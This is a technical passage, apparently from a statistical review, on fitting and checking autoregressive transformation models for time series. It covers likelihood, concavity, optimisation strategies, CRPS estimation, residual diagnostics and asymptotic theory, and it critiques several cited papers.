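| AT(p), lags only | h⁻¹(m_t + z_α) | Centre, spread and shape, all through one number | Distribution functions never cross |
| GAMLSS | Quantile of the chosen family | Usually up to four parameters | Only shapes within the family |
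| Location-scale transformation | h⁻¹(σ_t(μ_t + z_α)) | Location and scale on the transformed scale | Two numbers determine the shape |
| Penalized transformation, conditional shape | μ_t + σ_t h_t⁻¹(z_α) | Mean, standard deviation and shape, separately | Type of tail comes from F_Z |

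## Fitting by maximum likelihood

The unknowns in the AT(p) model are the Bernstein coefficients ϑ, which determine h, and the lag coefficients ρ. Maximum likelihood picks the values that give the observed series the highest density. This is the same as picking the values with the best average log score on the fitting data.

### The log-likelihood

Given the past, the density of Y_t at y_t is f_Z(h(y_t) − m_t) h′(y_t), where m_t = Σ ρ_j h(y_{t-j}). Taking logarithms and adding up over time gives

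ℓ(ϑ, ρ) = Σ_{t=p+1}^{T} { log f_Z(h(y_t) − Σ_j ρ_j h(y_{t-j})) + log h′(y_t) }.

The density term, log f_Z(…), measures how well the lags predict the outcome on the transformed scale. With a normal base it equals −½ log(2π) − z_t²/2, where z_t is the prediction error on that scale, so it is largest when the errors are small. This term could not be used alone to estimate h, because a function h that is zero everywhere makes every error zero and gives the term the same value for every outcome.

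The slope term, log h′(y_t), rules out an h that is flat at an observation, because the term falls to minus infinity as h′(y_t) approaches zero. A steeper h raises the slope term but also spreads out the transformed values, which enlarges the errors, so the likelihood is highest where these two effects balance. Hothorn and colleagues stress that log h′ is not a penalty. It is part of the density and has no tuning constant.

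The conditional density of y_t includes only the slope at the current value, because conditioning on the past values fixes them. A small change in y_t therefore moves h(y_t) by h′(y_t) times that change and leaves m_t unchanged. The joint density of the whole series gives the same result. Each error z_t depends only on y_t and earlier values, so the matrix of derivatives of the errors with respect to the observations is triangular. Its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are the slopes h′(y_t).

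*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Vector AutoRegressive To Anything (VARTA) model* (Andersson and Karlis, 2025) derives the corresponding likelihood for several series. The model starts from a Gaussian autoregression and transforms each series to a distribution the analyst chooses, such as the Weibull distribution for wind speeds. For a single series, it is an AT(p) model with a normal base and a parametric h. The likelihood includes the density of the first observation when there is one lag. With more lags, it is conditional on the first few values, like the formula above.

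As an example of a likelihood contribution, take the earlier transformation with ϑ = (−3, −0.2, 0.2, 3) on [0, 1], a normal base distribution and ρ = 0.6, and suppose the series moves from 0.25 to 0.5.

- The lag gives h(0.25) = −1.275, so m = 0.6 × (−1.275) = −0.765.
- The outcome gives h(0.5) = 0, so z = 0.765 and the density term is −0.919 − 0.293 = −1.212.
- The slope is h′(0.5) = 4.8, so the slope term is 1.569.

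The contribution to the log-likelihood is 0.357, which corresponds to a density of 1.43. With ρ = 0 it would have been 0.650, because this step went back to the middle of the range. Other steps will favor values of ρ further from 0, and the estimate is the value that maximizes the sum of all the contributions.

### Concave in ϑ and in ρ, but not in both

A concave function has no local maxima below its highest value, so an optimiser that climbs steadily cannot get stuck. To see how far this helps here, write the error in terms of the basis functions:

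z_t = Σ_m ϑ_m [ b_{m,M}(ỹ_t) − Σ_j ρ_j b_{m,M}(ỹ_{t-j}) ].

For fixed ρ, the error and the slope h′(y_t) are both linear in ϑ. If f_Z is log-concave, the log-density term is a concave function of the error, so it is concave in ϑ. The logarithm of the slope is also concave in ϑ, and so is their sum, the log-likelihood. The ordering constraints ϑ_0 < … < ϑ_M are linear and therefore define a convex region. Finding the best h for a given ρ is thus a convex optimisation problem, and it remains one if we add a covariate shift r(x) that is linear in its coefficients.

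When ϑ is fixed, the slope term is constant and the error is linear in ρ, so the log-likelihood is again concave in ρ. With a normal base, maximizing over ρ is a least-squares regression of h(y_t) on its own lags, without an intercept.

The log-likelihood may not be concave because it contains the products ρ_j ϑ_m. With one lag and a normal base, if the series stays at the same value for two periods and h equals c there, the error is (1 − ρ)c. This error is zero at (ρ, c) = (0, 0) and (1, 2), but 0.5 at their midpoint, (0.5, 1). If the slope of h is the same in all three cases, the log-likelihood contribution is 0.125 lower at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not concave.

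A longer series does not remove this problem. At ρ = 1, adding a constant to every ϑ_m cancels out of every error, so the log-likelihood is constant along a line. A concave function that is constant along one line is constant along every parallel line. But at ρ = 0, adding the same constant changes the log-likelihood, so the log-likelihood is not jointly concave in ρ and the ϑ_m.

Hothorn (2024), in *On Nonparanormal Likelihoods*, proves the analogous result for several continuous outcomes that become jointly normal once each has been transformed separately. The negative log-likelihood is then biconvex, meaning it is convex in either the transformations or the dependence structure when the other is held fixed.

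### Starting values and search strategies

Blockwise concavity suggests alternating between the two easy problems:

1. Set ρ = 0 and estimate h, ignoring the lags.
2. Given h, estimate ρ.
3. Given ρ, estimate h again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

No step can lower the log-likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a point where changing both blocks together would raise it, even though changing either one alone would not. It is therefore worth running from several starting values. With a single lag, a grid search over ρ is safer. The problem in ϑ is concave for every ρ, so one can solve it at each grid value and keep the best solution, which locates the global maximum up to the spacing of the grid.

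Steps 1 and 2 also provide starting values for an optimiser that updates all parameters together. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) recommends starting from such separately estimated transformations for a closely related likelihood. In a time series, the transformation needs rescaling first, because step 1 gives the transformed series a variance of about 1, whereas the AT(1) model with a normal base gives it a variance of 1/(1 − ρ²). If step 2 yields ρ = 0.6, multiplying all the ϑ's by 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 corrects the scale.

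Hothorn compared four fitting strategies on four blood markers from 403 people with and without liver cancer. The likelihood for these data was not even biconvex, because some measurements exceeded the detection limit.

| Strategy | Log-likelihood | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations first, then dependence | −5,295.4 | 0.7 |
| One outcome at a time | −5,282.4 | 10.9 |
| Alternating | −5,269.0 | 50.4 |
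| All parameters together | −5,268.3 | 24.3 |

Alternating came close to the joint search but took twice as long. In a simpler version with straight-line transformations, where a convex solver can find the true maximum, the joint search reached the same log-likelihood to three decimals. Andersson and Karlis report that their optimiser always converged in simulations when started from separately fitted Weibull distributions and an ordinary autoregression. The lack of joint concavity therefore looks manageable, at least for models of this size, but none of these experiments used an AT(p) model with a Bernstein polynomial.

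### From scaling to the choice of M, p and F_Z

The first step is to choose the interval [l, u], which should cover the training data with some margin and then stay fixed. A sensible initial h is a straight line from about −3 to 3. Parameters on very different scales slow an optimiser, so mlt, the R package by Hothorn and colleagues for transformation models, rescales them internally by default.

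The ordering constraints on the coefficients are still necessary because the slope term keeps h increasing only at the observations, not in the gaps between them. The package mostly uses constrained optimisers, which it tries in turn, keeping the first result that converges. It also offers two unconstrained optimisers, for which it sets the log-likelihood to minus infinity whenever the coefficients are out of order. These are probably faster, but the manual advises checking their results against a constrained solution.

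Another option is to write each step between neighbouring coefficients as an exponential, ϑ_m = ϑ_{m-1} + exp(γ_m), and optimise over the unconstrained γ's. The log-likelihood is then no longer concave for fixed ρ, but the change of variables is one-to-one and smooth, so it creates no new stationary points. But if two neighbouring coefficients are equal in the best fit, the corresponding γ tends to minus infinity during optimisation.

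Rügamer and colleagues fit the model as a neural network instead, using Adam, a version of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each update uses a small random batch of time points, which works because the log-likelihood is a sum over time points, provided that each one comes with its p lags. Batches also save memory, because evaluating all the basis functions in advance takes space proportional to T × M × p, whereas a batch needs only the values for its own time points. In their benchmark study, they used batches of 128 and up to 1,000 passes through the data, with early stopping. The parameters fitted this way do not exactly maximize the likelihood.

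Adding a lag or raising M never lowers the maximized log-likelihood on the training data, so it cannot be used to choose M or p. Raising M cannot lower it because any Bernstein polynomial with ordered coefficients can also be written as one of the next higher order, with its coefficients still in order. Rügamer and colleagues suggest adding lags one at a time and comparing likelihoods, and in their benchmarks they tried M = 5, 10 and 30 with one, two or three lags. The comparison should use the log score on a later stretch of data or an information criterion that penalizes the M + 1 + p parameters. It should also score the same time points for every p, because otherwise the model with three lags skips two observations that the model with one lag is scored on.

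F_Z can be chosen in the same way, because changing the base distribution adds no parameters. The mlt package offers the normal, logistic, exponential, Laplace and Cauchy distributions, and two extreme value distributions. The Cauchy density is not log-concave, so using it for heavy-tailed data means that even the problem in ϑ alone may have several local maxima.

### Run times

Rügamer and colleagues timed two implementations of the ATM, a plain one in R and the neural network, against ARIMA (the AR model extended by differencing and moving-average terms) and the forecasting package Prophet. The average times over ten runs, presumably in seconds, were as follows.

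| Observations | ATM, plain | ATM, neural network | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 22.2 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 31.3 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 3.92 | 28.8 | 0.118 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 94.6 | 32.3 | 1.12 | 34.0 |

The plain version is clearly faster than the network for up to 10,000 observations. At 100,000 it takes three times as long as the network, because its time grows 24-fold when the data grow tenfold. The network's time hardly changes because it uses small batches and early stopping. Even at the largest size, ARIMA is 29 times faster than the quicker ATM. These times are for a single fit. A search over three values of M and three of p needs nine fits, which take the network about five minutes, so computing time is rarely a reason to avoid the model for a single series. It could be a reason when thousands of series each need a separate model.

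### Why likelihoods need the slope term to be comparable

Many analysts first choose a transformation, often a Box–Cox power, and then fit an AR model to the transformed series. The likelihoods that the AR software reports for different powers are not comparable, because the densities are in different units.

Omitting the slope term from the likelihood can make a log transformation appear to fit much better than it does. Take independent outcomes around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. A normal distribution fitted to them has an average log density of −1.42 − log 100 = −6.02. Their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a normal distribution fitted to the logarithms has an average log density of −1.42 − log 0.1 = 0.88. The difference of 6.9 per observation is entirely an artefact of the units. The slope of the logarithm is 1/y, so the missing slope term is about −log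 1,000 = −6.91, and adding it brings the log model to about −6.02 as well. The two models fit equally well because a normal and a log-normal distribution are almost the same when the relative spread is this small.

For a power λ, the slope terms add up to (λ − 1) Σ log y_t. Box and Cox accounted for this sum by dividing the transformed values by g^{λ−1}, where g is the geometric mean of the observations. The product of the slopes is then 1, so the powers can be compared by their error variances alone.

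### Choosing the transformation first or estimating everything together

A deeper flaw in the usual two-step procedure is that it tends to pick λ to make the levels of the series look normal. An autoregression requires normal errors rather than normal levels, and the two aims can conflict when the series has a trend.

Britto (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis*, addresses this for series that grow by accumulating random increments. The aim is a transformed series whose averages over time converge to the averages over many hypothetical realisations, a property called ergodicity. In the simplest case Britto looks for the power that makes the increments of the transformed series independent and normal with constant variance. After the geometric-mean scaling, the log-likelihood, maximised over the other parameters, is

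L(λ) = −((T − 1)/2) log σ̂²(λ),

up to a constant, where σ̂²(λ) is the sample variance of the increments. In the terms used here, this is an AT(1) model with ρ fixed at 1, a drift and a power function for h.

Britto simulated ten paths of a process that grows by random percentages, which needs a log transformation (λ = 0), and ten of a process that grows by random amounts, which needs none (λ = 1). Each path covered three trading years. The new criterion gave values close to the correct λ on both kinds of path, while the ordinary Box–Cox procedure, applied to the levels, gave widely scattered values.

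The data contain less information about λ when the series varies little compared with its level. When Britto raised the starting value of the additive process from 1 to 100, the likelihood became almost flat in λ, because every power is nearly a straight line over a narrow range far from zero. The transformations then fit the data about equally well, so the peak of the likelihood is not evidence for the transformation found there.

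Better transformations did not clearly improve forecasts. Britto forecast 245 quarterly US economic series one step ahead over the final 48 quarters, and measured absolute errors relative to a naive forecast. The median relative error was 0.61 with the new method, 0.66 with Box–Cox on the levels and 0.58 with the database's standard choice between a logarithm and no transformation. The results favour choosing a transformation for the increments instead of the levels, but the database's standard choice did at least as well. These were point forecasts, so the results do not show which transformation gives the best predictive distribution.

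Britto leaves to future work the joint estimation of λ and the parameters of richer time-series models. For the simple random walk, the search over λ already finds the joint maximum because it optimises the other parameters at every λ. The AT(p) model estimates the lag coefficients together with the transformation and allows h any increasing shape that M permits. According to Rügamer and colleagues, this also brings the uncertainty about the transformation into the model. A two-step analysis treats the chosen λ as known, so it tends to understate the uncertainty of its forecasts.

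Fitting in two steps can be less accurate than fitting jointly. In Hothorn's liver-cancer example, the two-step fit was 27 log-likelihood units below the joint one. Hothorn also simulated pairs of skewed variables with a Gaussian copula. With small samples of 10 to 50 pairs, two-step estimates of the correlation were slightly more biased than joint ones, and so were their standard errors. In the larger of these samples, the estimated correlations agreed. Chen and colleagues found severe bias in two-step estimates, but it arose with strong tail dependence, which an AT(p) model cannot represent. For a long series and a normal base, a two-step fit with a flexible h may therefore lose little accuracy. The benchmark study by Rügamer and colleagues does not measure this loss, because its Box–Cox competitor uses no lags.

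### Estimating by CRPS instead

Any strictly proper score can replace the log score as the criterion for fitting. Choosing ϑ and ρ to minimise the average CRPS,

1/(T − p) × Σ_t ∫ (F_Z(h(z) − m_t) − 1{z ≥ y_t})² dz,

also leads to the true parameters in the limit if the model is correct. Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann fitted their conditional transformation models in this way.

The CRPS requires no density and hence no slope term. It can be estimated from simulated outcomes as the average distance between simulated and observed values minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated values. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as a way to fit transformations of many variables at once when the determinant takes a lot of computation or the inverse has no closed form. The AT(p) model gains nothing from this approach, because its determinant is a product of slopes that require almost no computation,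 whereas simulating outcomes would require inverting h numerically.

The CRPS does offer robustness to extreme outcomes. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the derivative of the log score with respect to the mean is z/σ, which grows without limit as the outcome moves away from the mean. The derivative of the CRPS is 1 − 2Φ(z), which stays between −1 and 1. Under the CRPS, an outcome 5.35 standard deviations out, like the Red River crest under the narrow forecast, therefore has hardly more influence on the fitted mean than one 2 standard deviations out.

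When the model is correct, minimising the CRPS gives less precise estimates than maximum likelihood. For independent normal data, a short calculation gives the CRPS estimate of the mean an efficiency of 95% and that of the standard deviation 81%, so maximum likelihood would need only 95 or 81 observations to do as well as the CRPS with 100. The loss was larger in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, a 2013 paper on models for joint extremes, where the estimators were about half as efficient as maximum likelihood in a simple case with a tractable likelihood. Waghmare and Ziegel write that the CRPS also gives too much weight to observations from widely dispersed distributions, which matters for a series whose volatility changes. The CRPS objective also lacks the log-likelihood's concavity in ϑ, even if h is a straight line.

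Maximum likelihood is thus the default for the AT(p) model. Minimizing the CRPS is worth considering if the data contain gross errors, or if users will judge the forecasts by CRPS and the model is only an approximation. When the model is wrong, the parameters that maximize the likelihood differ from those that minimize the CRPS.

### Checking the residuals

A fitted model should leave residuals

ẑ_t = ĥ(y_t) − Σ_j ρ̂_j ĥ(y_{t-j})

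that follow F_Z and are independent over time. In the worked example the residual is 0.765, and F_Z(0.765) = 0.78 is its PIT value, so the two kinds of check use the same information. A quantile–quantile plot against F_Z shows departures in the tails more clearly than a PIT histogram.

The basic checks for dependence over time are a plot of the residuals' autocorrelations and the Ljung–Box test, which combines several autocorrelations into one statistic. The analyst should repeat both on the squared residuals to detect changing volatility. A plot of the residuals against the prediction m_t is also useful. If their spread grows as m_t rises, the model needs a scale term as well as a shift.

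Passing the distribution check on the training data means little when M is large, because h was fitted to make the residuals resemble F_Z. Andersson and Karlis make a related point about small samples, where the assumptions concern the true errors but the analyst sees only estimates of them. With 500 independent errors, 95% of lag-one autocorrelations fall within ±0.088. For the residuals of a fitted Gaussian AR(1) model with ρ = 0.6, the range is only about ±0.053, so an autocorrelation of 0.07 is a warning sign even though it falls within the usual bands.

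The analyst can avoid this by computing the residuals on later data not used in the fit, which is simple but requires enough data to spare. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate many series from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and check how often the residuals look as bad as those from the real data.

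## What maximum likelihood guarantees, and under which conditions

Residual checks can expose a bad model, but they do not measure how far the estimated h and ρ_j may be from their true values. Asymptotic theory describes how the estimates behave as the sample grows. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value. It is asymptotically normal if its error, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, approaches a normal distribution, which justifies the usual standard errors and confidence intervals. Both properties hold only under certain conditions, some of which are harder to meet in a time series than in independent data.

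### Independent data and a fixed number of coefficients

Hothorn and colleagues prove three theorems for N independent observations and a transformation with a fixed number of coefficients. According to the first, the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones, ϑ*, if three conditions hold. The coefficients must lie in a closed and bounded set, the log-densities must not be too extreme on average, and the expected log-likelihood must be clearly lower everywhere outside a neighbourhood of ϑ*. The second theorem gives the distribution of the error:

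√N (ϑ̂ − ϑ*) → N(0, I⁻¹).

Here I is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of one observation's log-likelihood at its peak. A more sharply curved likelihood gives a more precise estimate. According to the third theorem, the average curvature at the estimated coefficients is a consistent estimate of I.

Asymptotic normality also requires the basis functions to be linearly independent. As printed, the condition requires the same of their derivatives, which is impossible for Bernstein polynomials because the basis functions sum to 1 and their derivatives therefore sum to 0. This error is harmless with a normal base distribution, because linear independence of the basis functions is enough to make I invertible.

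Because h(y) is a weighted sum of the coefficients, a standard error for ĥ(y) follows directly, and F_Z turns a confidence interval for h(y) into one for a probability. With M = 1 and a normal base, the variance of ĥ(y) is (1 + z²/2)/N at the point where h(y) = z. For N = 500 and z = 3, the standard error is 0.105, and an estimated exceedance probability of 0.135% has a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.26%. The upper end is almost four times the lower one, even though this model assumes the shape is normal. Estimating the shape usually makes the tails more uncertain.

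### When the polynomial grows with the sample

With M fixed, the theorems assume that the true h is exactly a polynomial of order M. Sieve estimation relaxes this by letting M grow slowly with the sample size, so that the polynomial can approach any smooth h. Hothorn and colleagues cite a convergence rate of N^{2/5} for this case, which comes from McLain and Ghosh (2009), *Estimation of Time Transformation Models with Bernstein Polynomials*. McLain and Ghosh consider independent survival times, some known only to exceed a certain value. They assume that h is bounded, with two bounded and continuous derivatives, and let M grow in proportion to N^{1/5}.

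At this rate the error of ĥ shrinks like N^{−2/5}, so halving it takes 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times at the parametric rate of N^{−1/2}. Estimates of covariate effects that enter as a shift still converge at the parametric rate. They are asymptotically normal, with the smallest variance attainable when h is unknown.

The proof of the N^{2/5} rate has a doubtful step, however. It approximates h by the polynomial with coefficients h(m/M) and bounds the error by a constant times M^{−2}. For h(y) = y² on [0, 1], that polynomial is y² + y(1 − y)/M, so the error shrinks only like 1/M. If no better bound than 1/M is available, the rest of the argument gives a rate of N^{1/3}, with M growing like N^{1/3}. Other coefficients can give a smaller error (some choice reproduces y² exactly), and the published rate may well be right, but it may require more than two derivatives. *Efficient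 and Robust Density Estimation Using Bernstein Type Polynomials* (2014) gives an approximation error of order M^{−(r+α)/2} for densities, where r is the number of derivatives and α measures the smoothness of the last one. By that formula, an error of order M^{−2} requires about four derivatives.

Simulations by McLain and Ghosh show that intervals can cover the true values too rarely when M is too small. With exponential survival times and M = 4, nominal 95% intervals for two covariate effects contained the true values only 89% and 88% of the time, compared with 93% and 94% for M = 13. In a second setting, coverage was between 93% and 95% for every M they tried. They conclude that slight overfitting does less damage than underfitting, and recommend choosing M by the Akaike information criterion.

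### The three theorems for AT(p) models

Rügamer and colleagues state three corresponding theorems for time series. Let θ contain all the parameters, that is, the Bernstein coefficients, the lag coefficients and any covariate effects. Let θ* be the true value and ℓ_t(θ) the log-likelihood contribution of time t. As the length T of the series grows:

1. The estimate θ̂ converges to θ* with probability 1.
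2. Its error is at most of order √(log log T / T), and √T (θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, I⁻¹ J I⁻¹), where I = −E[∂²ℓ_t/∂θ∂θ′] is the expected curvature and J = E[(∂ℓ_t/∂θ)(∂ℓ_t/∂θ)′] is the variance of the score, both at θ*. (The score is the gradient of ℓ_t.)
3. Averages of the observed curvatures and squared scores, evaluated at θ̂, are consistent estimates of I and J.

The proof applies a general result from Ling and McAleer (2010), *A general asymptotic theory for time-series models*, to the AT(p) model. The result requires the following conditions.

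| Condition | Needed for | Meaning for an AT(p) model |
|---|---|---|
| The series is strictly stationary and ergodic | Everything | Stable lag coefficients, no trend |
| The parameter set is closed and bounded, with θ* in its interior | Everything | Strictly increasing Bernstein coefficients |
| The expected log-likelihood is bounded above and has a single maximiser, θ* | Consistency | No two parameter values give the same forecasts |
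| Given the past, the score has mean zero, and its variance is finite and invertible | Normality | A correctly specified predictive distribution |
| The expected curvature is invertible and finite near θ* | Normality | No redundant parameters |

Apart from finite starting values, Rügamer and colleagues list only stationarity and ergodicity as conditions for their consistency theorem, whereas Ling and McAleer also require a single maximiser. The numbering may explain the omission, because condition 1(i) is the single maximiser in one paper and stationarity in the other.

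The theorem would be false without uniqueness. For example, if the shift r(x) contains a free intercept, adding a constant c to h and subtracting c(1 − Σ ρ_j) from the intercept leaves every forecast unchanged. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the estimates have no single value to converge to. To prevent this, the analyst has to drop the intercept or fix one of the Bernstein coefficients.

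After the theorem, Rügamer and colleagues write that the uniqueness condition holds unless the basis is badly behaved, and they cite Hothorn and colleagues for this. But Hothorn and colleagues say this only about the bound on the log-likelihood. For uniqueness they rely on the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, and the AT(p) log-likelihood is not jointly concave in ϑ and ρ.

For a correct model without an intercept, there is a direct argument. The log score is strictly proper, so only the true predictive distribution maximises its expected value. It remains to show that two different parameter values cannot produce the same predictive distribution. If (h, ρ) and (h̃, ρ̃) did, then for all values y of the outcome and y_j of the lags

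h(y) − h̃(y) = Σ [ρ_j h(y_j) − ρ̃_j h̃(y_j)].

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on the lags, so both equal some constant c, and h̃ = h − c. Varying one lag at a time shows that ρ̃_j = ρ_j. The equation then reduces to c = c Σ ρ_j, so c = 0 unless the lag coefficients sum to 1. In a stationary model they sum to less than 1, so the parameters are unique.

### Stationarity on the transformed scale

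An AT(p) model without covariates is an ordinary autoregression for W_t = h(Y_t). If all roots of 1 − ρ_1 z − … − ρ_p z^p lie outside the unit circle, which for p = 1 means |ρ| < 1, the autoregression has a stationary solution that is a weighted sum of present and past independent errors. Straumann and Mikosch (2006), in *Quasi-Maximum-Likelihood Estimation in Conditionally Heteroscedastic Time Series*, quote the standard result that applying one fixed function to a stationary and ergodic sequence at every time gives another such sequence. The original series Y_t = h⁻¹(W_t) is therefore also stationary and ergodic.

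This argument requires h to reach every real number, because W_t can. Suppose h is a polynomial whose values run only from −3 to 3, with ρ = 0.6 and a normal base. The long-run standard deviation of W_t is 1.25, so W_t falls outside that range about 1.6% of the time, and h⁻¹ is undefined there. The score condition also fails. After a transformed value of 2.5, the prediction is m = 1.5, and 6.7% of the predictive probability lies above 3. If the model assigns that probability to no outcome, the density does not integrate to 1, and the score no longer has mean zero given the past. Extending h as a straight line beyond each end removes both problems. The choice of extension therefore matters more in a time series than for a single distribution, because the lags repeatedly move the forecast towards the ends of the interval.

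Many series are not stationary, although Rügamer and colleagues call stationarity a realistic assumption. A random walk, a common model for exchange rates, has coefficients that sum to 1, so it is not stationary and h is identified only up to a constant. A trend in r(x) also breaks stationarity. So does a fixed seasonal effect, because January then has a different distribution from July. Treating each year as one observation of twelve monthly values can restore stationarity in the seasonal case, and Ling and McAleer allow such vector series. Covariates cause no difficulty if they are stationary, and ergodic together with the errors.

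*Asymptotic Normality of the Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Multidimensional Causal Processes* (Bardet and Wintenberger, 2007) gives a condition for stationarity that also covers a nonlinear lag function g, for which polynomial roots can't be used. Suppose that changing the j-th lag by one unit changes g by at most α_j. If the α_j sum to less than 1, a unique stationary and ergodic solution exists. For a linear g with some negative coefficients, this condition is stricter than necessary because it sums the coefficients' absolute values.

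Location-scale models have stationarity conditions of their own. For GARCH with one lag of each kind, Straumann and Mikosch give the condition

E[log(b + aε_t²)] < 0.

The stationarity condition allows infinite variance. With normal errors and b = 0, the series is stationary for every a up to about 3.56, but its variance is infinite once a reaches 1.

### Ordering constraints and the interior of the parameter set

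The normal approximation fails when the true parameter value lies on the boundary of the parameter space, because the estimates cannot err in every direction. For example, if the true values of two neighbouring Bernstein coefficients are equal, the monotonicity constraint forces their estimated difference to be zero or positive. That difference is exactly zero with positive probability, so its distribution is not normal, however long the series is.

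Whether θ* lies on the boundary depends on M, even when h itself does not change. The cubic that gave the two-peaked density earlier has these coefficients at successive orders:

| M | Coefficients of the same h | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3, 1, −1, 3 | Excluded |
| 4 | −3, 0, 0, 0, 3 | On the boundary |
| 5 | −3, −0.6, 0, 0, 0.6, 3 | On the boundary |
| 6 | −3, −1, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 1, 3 | In the interior |

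At M = 3 the constrained model is wrong. At M = 4 and M = 5 it is correct and consistent, but the normal theory does not apply to all its coefficients. All the conditions on ϑ are met only when M is at least 6.

A very large M causes much the same problem in practice. The true steps between neighbouring coefficients become small and each coefficient becomes harder to estimate, so the constraints often bind in finite samples. When several estimated steps are zero, standard errors computed from the curvature of the log-likelihood are unreliable. Estimated probabilities are usually more stable than individual coefficients, because errors in neighbouring coefficients partly cancel.

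The theorems also assume that M and p are fixed in advance. They do not cover choosing between M = 5, 10 and 30 using the same data, or letting M grow with T. McLain and Ghosh analyze a growing M, but only for independent observations.

### What the simulations show

Rügamer and colleagues compared standard AR software with the equivalent AT(p) model, using the first p of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 as the true coefficients. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, for all the lag orders they tried.

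| T | AR, p = 1 | AT, p = 1 | AR, p = 2 | AT, p = 2 | AR, p = 5 | AT, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Both errors fall as T grows, as the consistency theorem predicts. For the AR model with one lag, the theoretical variance is (1 − 0.4²)/5,000, or 0.017 on the table's scale, close to the observed 0.019.

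The gap between the two models is more informative, because exact maximisation would have closed it. The AT error is 1.25 to 1.4 times the AR error at the two smaller sample sizes and 2.5 to 3.2 times at the largest. Holding back data for early stopping explains little of this gap, since losing a tenth of a series raises the squared error by only about 11%. After allowing for that increase, the one-lag AT model has an excess squared error of about 0.0004 at both T = 1,000 and T = 5,000.

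An excess that does not shrink as T grows suggests that training stops at a roughly constant distance from the maximum. Here that distance would be about 0.02 in the coefficient, larger than the statistical error of 0.014 at T = 5,000. The figure for T = 1,000 is noisy, so this interpretation is plausible but uncertain. It matters because the theorems concern the global maximiser of the likelihood, and they extend to an approximate maximiser only if its distance from the maximum shrinks faster than 1/√T. A simple remedy is to start a constrained optimiser from the early-stopped fit and run it on all the data until it converges.

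The printed equivalence proof appears to rescale the lag coefficients, and Rügamer and colleagues write that they used its mapping to recover the AR coefficients. With Bernstein coefficients of −3 and 3, the printed formula would halve the AR coefficients, turning 0.4 into 0.2 and producing a squared error of 0.04. The error in the same table is 0.0006 at T = 5,000, so the software probably used the correct mapping.

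The comparison is less precise in the experiment where the AT model had to learn a hidden logarithm, because it uses only 20 replications. At T = 400 the squared errors, again multiplied by 100, were 0.52, 0.33 and 0.34 for one, two and four lags, against 0.33, 0.22 and 0.25 for an AR model fitted to the untransformed series. At T = 200 with one lag, the AT model had the smaller error, 0.49 against 0.65. Since it had less information, this must be chance or the effect of early stopping. The results show that the method works in this setting, but not exactly how much precision is lost by estimating h. The experiment also falls slightly outside the theorems, since a logarithm is not a polynomial and no finite M is exactly correct.

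A third experiment tests the normal approximation. Rügamer and colleagues fitted an AT(3) model to a hidden-log series with lag coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, repeated this 1,000 times and plotted the quantiles of the estimates against the theoretical quantiles. The points lay close to the diagonal for both the transformation and the parameters. This is good evidence for the formulas, but only for one stationary process whose transformation the model can approximate well. Coverage rates of confidence intervals would have been more informative for users. The result doesn't conflict with the optimisation gap, because the statistical error of a lag coefficient is about 0.035 with 800 observations, and an additional independent error of 0.02 would widen the distribution by only 15%.

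### The sandwich covariance

The matrix I⁻¹ J I⁻¹ is called a sandwich because J is between two copies of I⁻¹. The score variance J measures how much the gradient fluctuates from one time point to the next, and the curvature I determines how far a given fluctuation moves the estimate.

If the model is correct, I and J are equal and the sandwich reduces to I⁻¹, the covariance in the theorem for independent data. This follows from the fact that a density integrates to 1 for every θ. Differentiating that identity once shows that the expected score is zero at θ*, and differentiating it again shows that I = J. The AT(p) theorems assume a correct model, so the sandwich is not needed there. A large difference between the estimates of I and J is a warning that the model is wrong.

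When the model is wrong, the inverse information can substantially understate the variance of an estimate. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution to independent errors that follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose kurtosis is 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The inverse information gives a variance of σ²/(2N) for the estimated standard deviation, while the sandwich formula gives σ²(9 − 1)/(4N), four times as much. Intervals based on the inverse information are then half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 67% of the time.

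In time series, the sandwich estimator in the third theorem does not protect against every kind of misspecification. Its formula for J assumes that the score is unpredictable from the past, so that scores at different times are uncorrelated. A model with the wrong dynamics can produce correlated scores, and J then has to include their covariances across time, which the estimator leaves out.

### Wrong errors and wrong transformations

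Location-scale models have a form of insurance that transformation models mostly lack. Suppose the errors ε_t have mean 0 and variance 1 but an unknown distribution. An analyst can maximise the normal likelihood anyway, a method called Gaussian quasi-maximum likelihood. If candidate parameters give the centre μ and the scale σ, the expected contribution given the past is, apart from a constant,

−½ [ log σ² + (σ_t² + (μ_t − μ)²)/σ² ].

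This expression depends on the true distribution only through its mean and variance, and it is largest at μ = μ_t and σ = σ_t. The estimates therefore converge to the right mean and variance equations even if the errors are skewed, heavy-tailed or two-peaked.

Bardet and Wintenberger prove this for a broad class of models. The main conditions are that different parameters imply different means or variances, that the variance stays away from zero, and that the influence of values in the distant past fades fast enough. Consistency requires errors with a finite second moment, and asymptotic normality requires a finite fourth moment. The estimator's asymptotic covariance again has the sandwich form.

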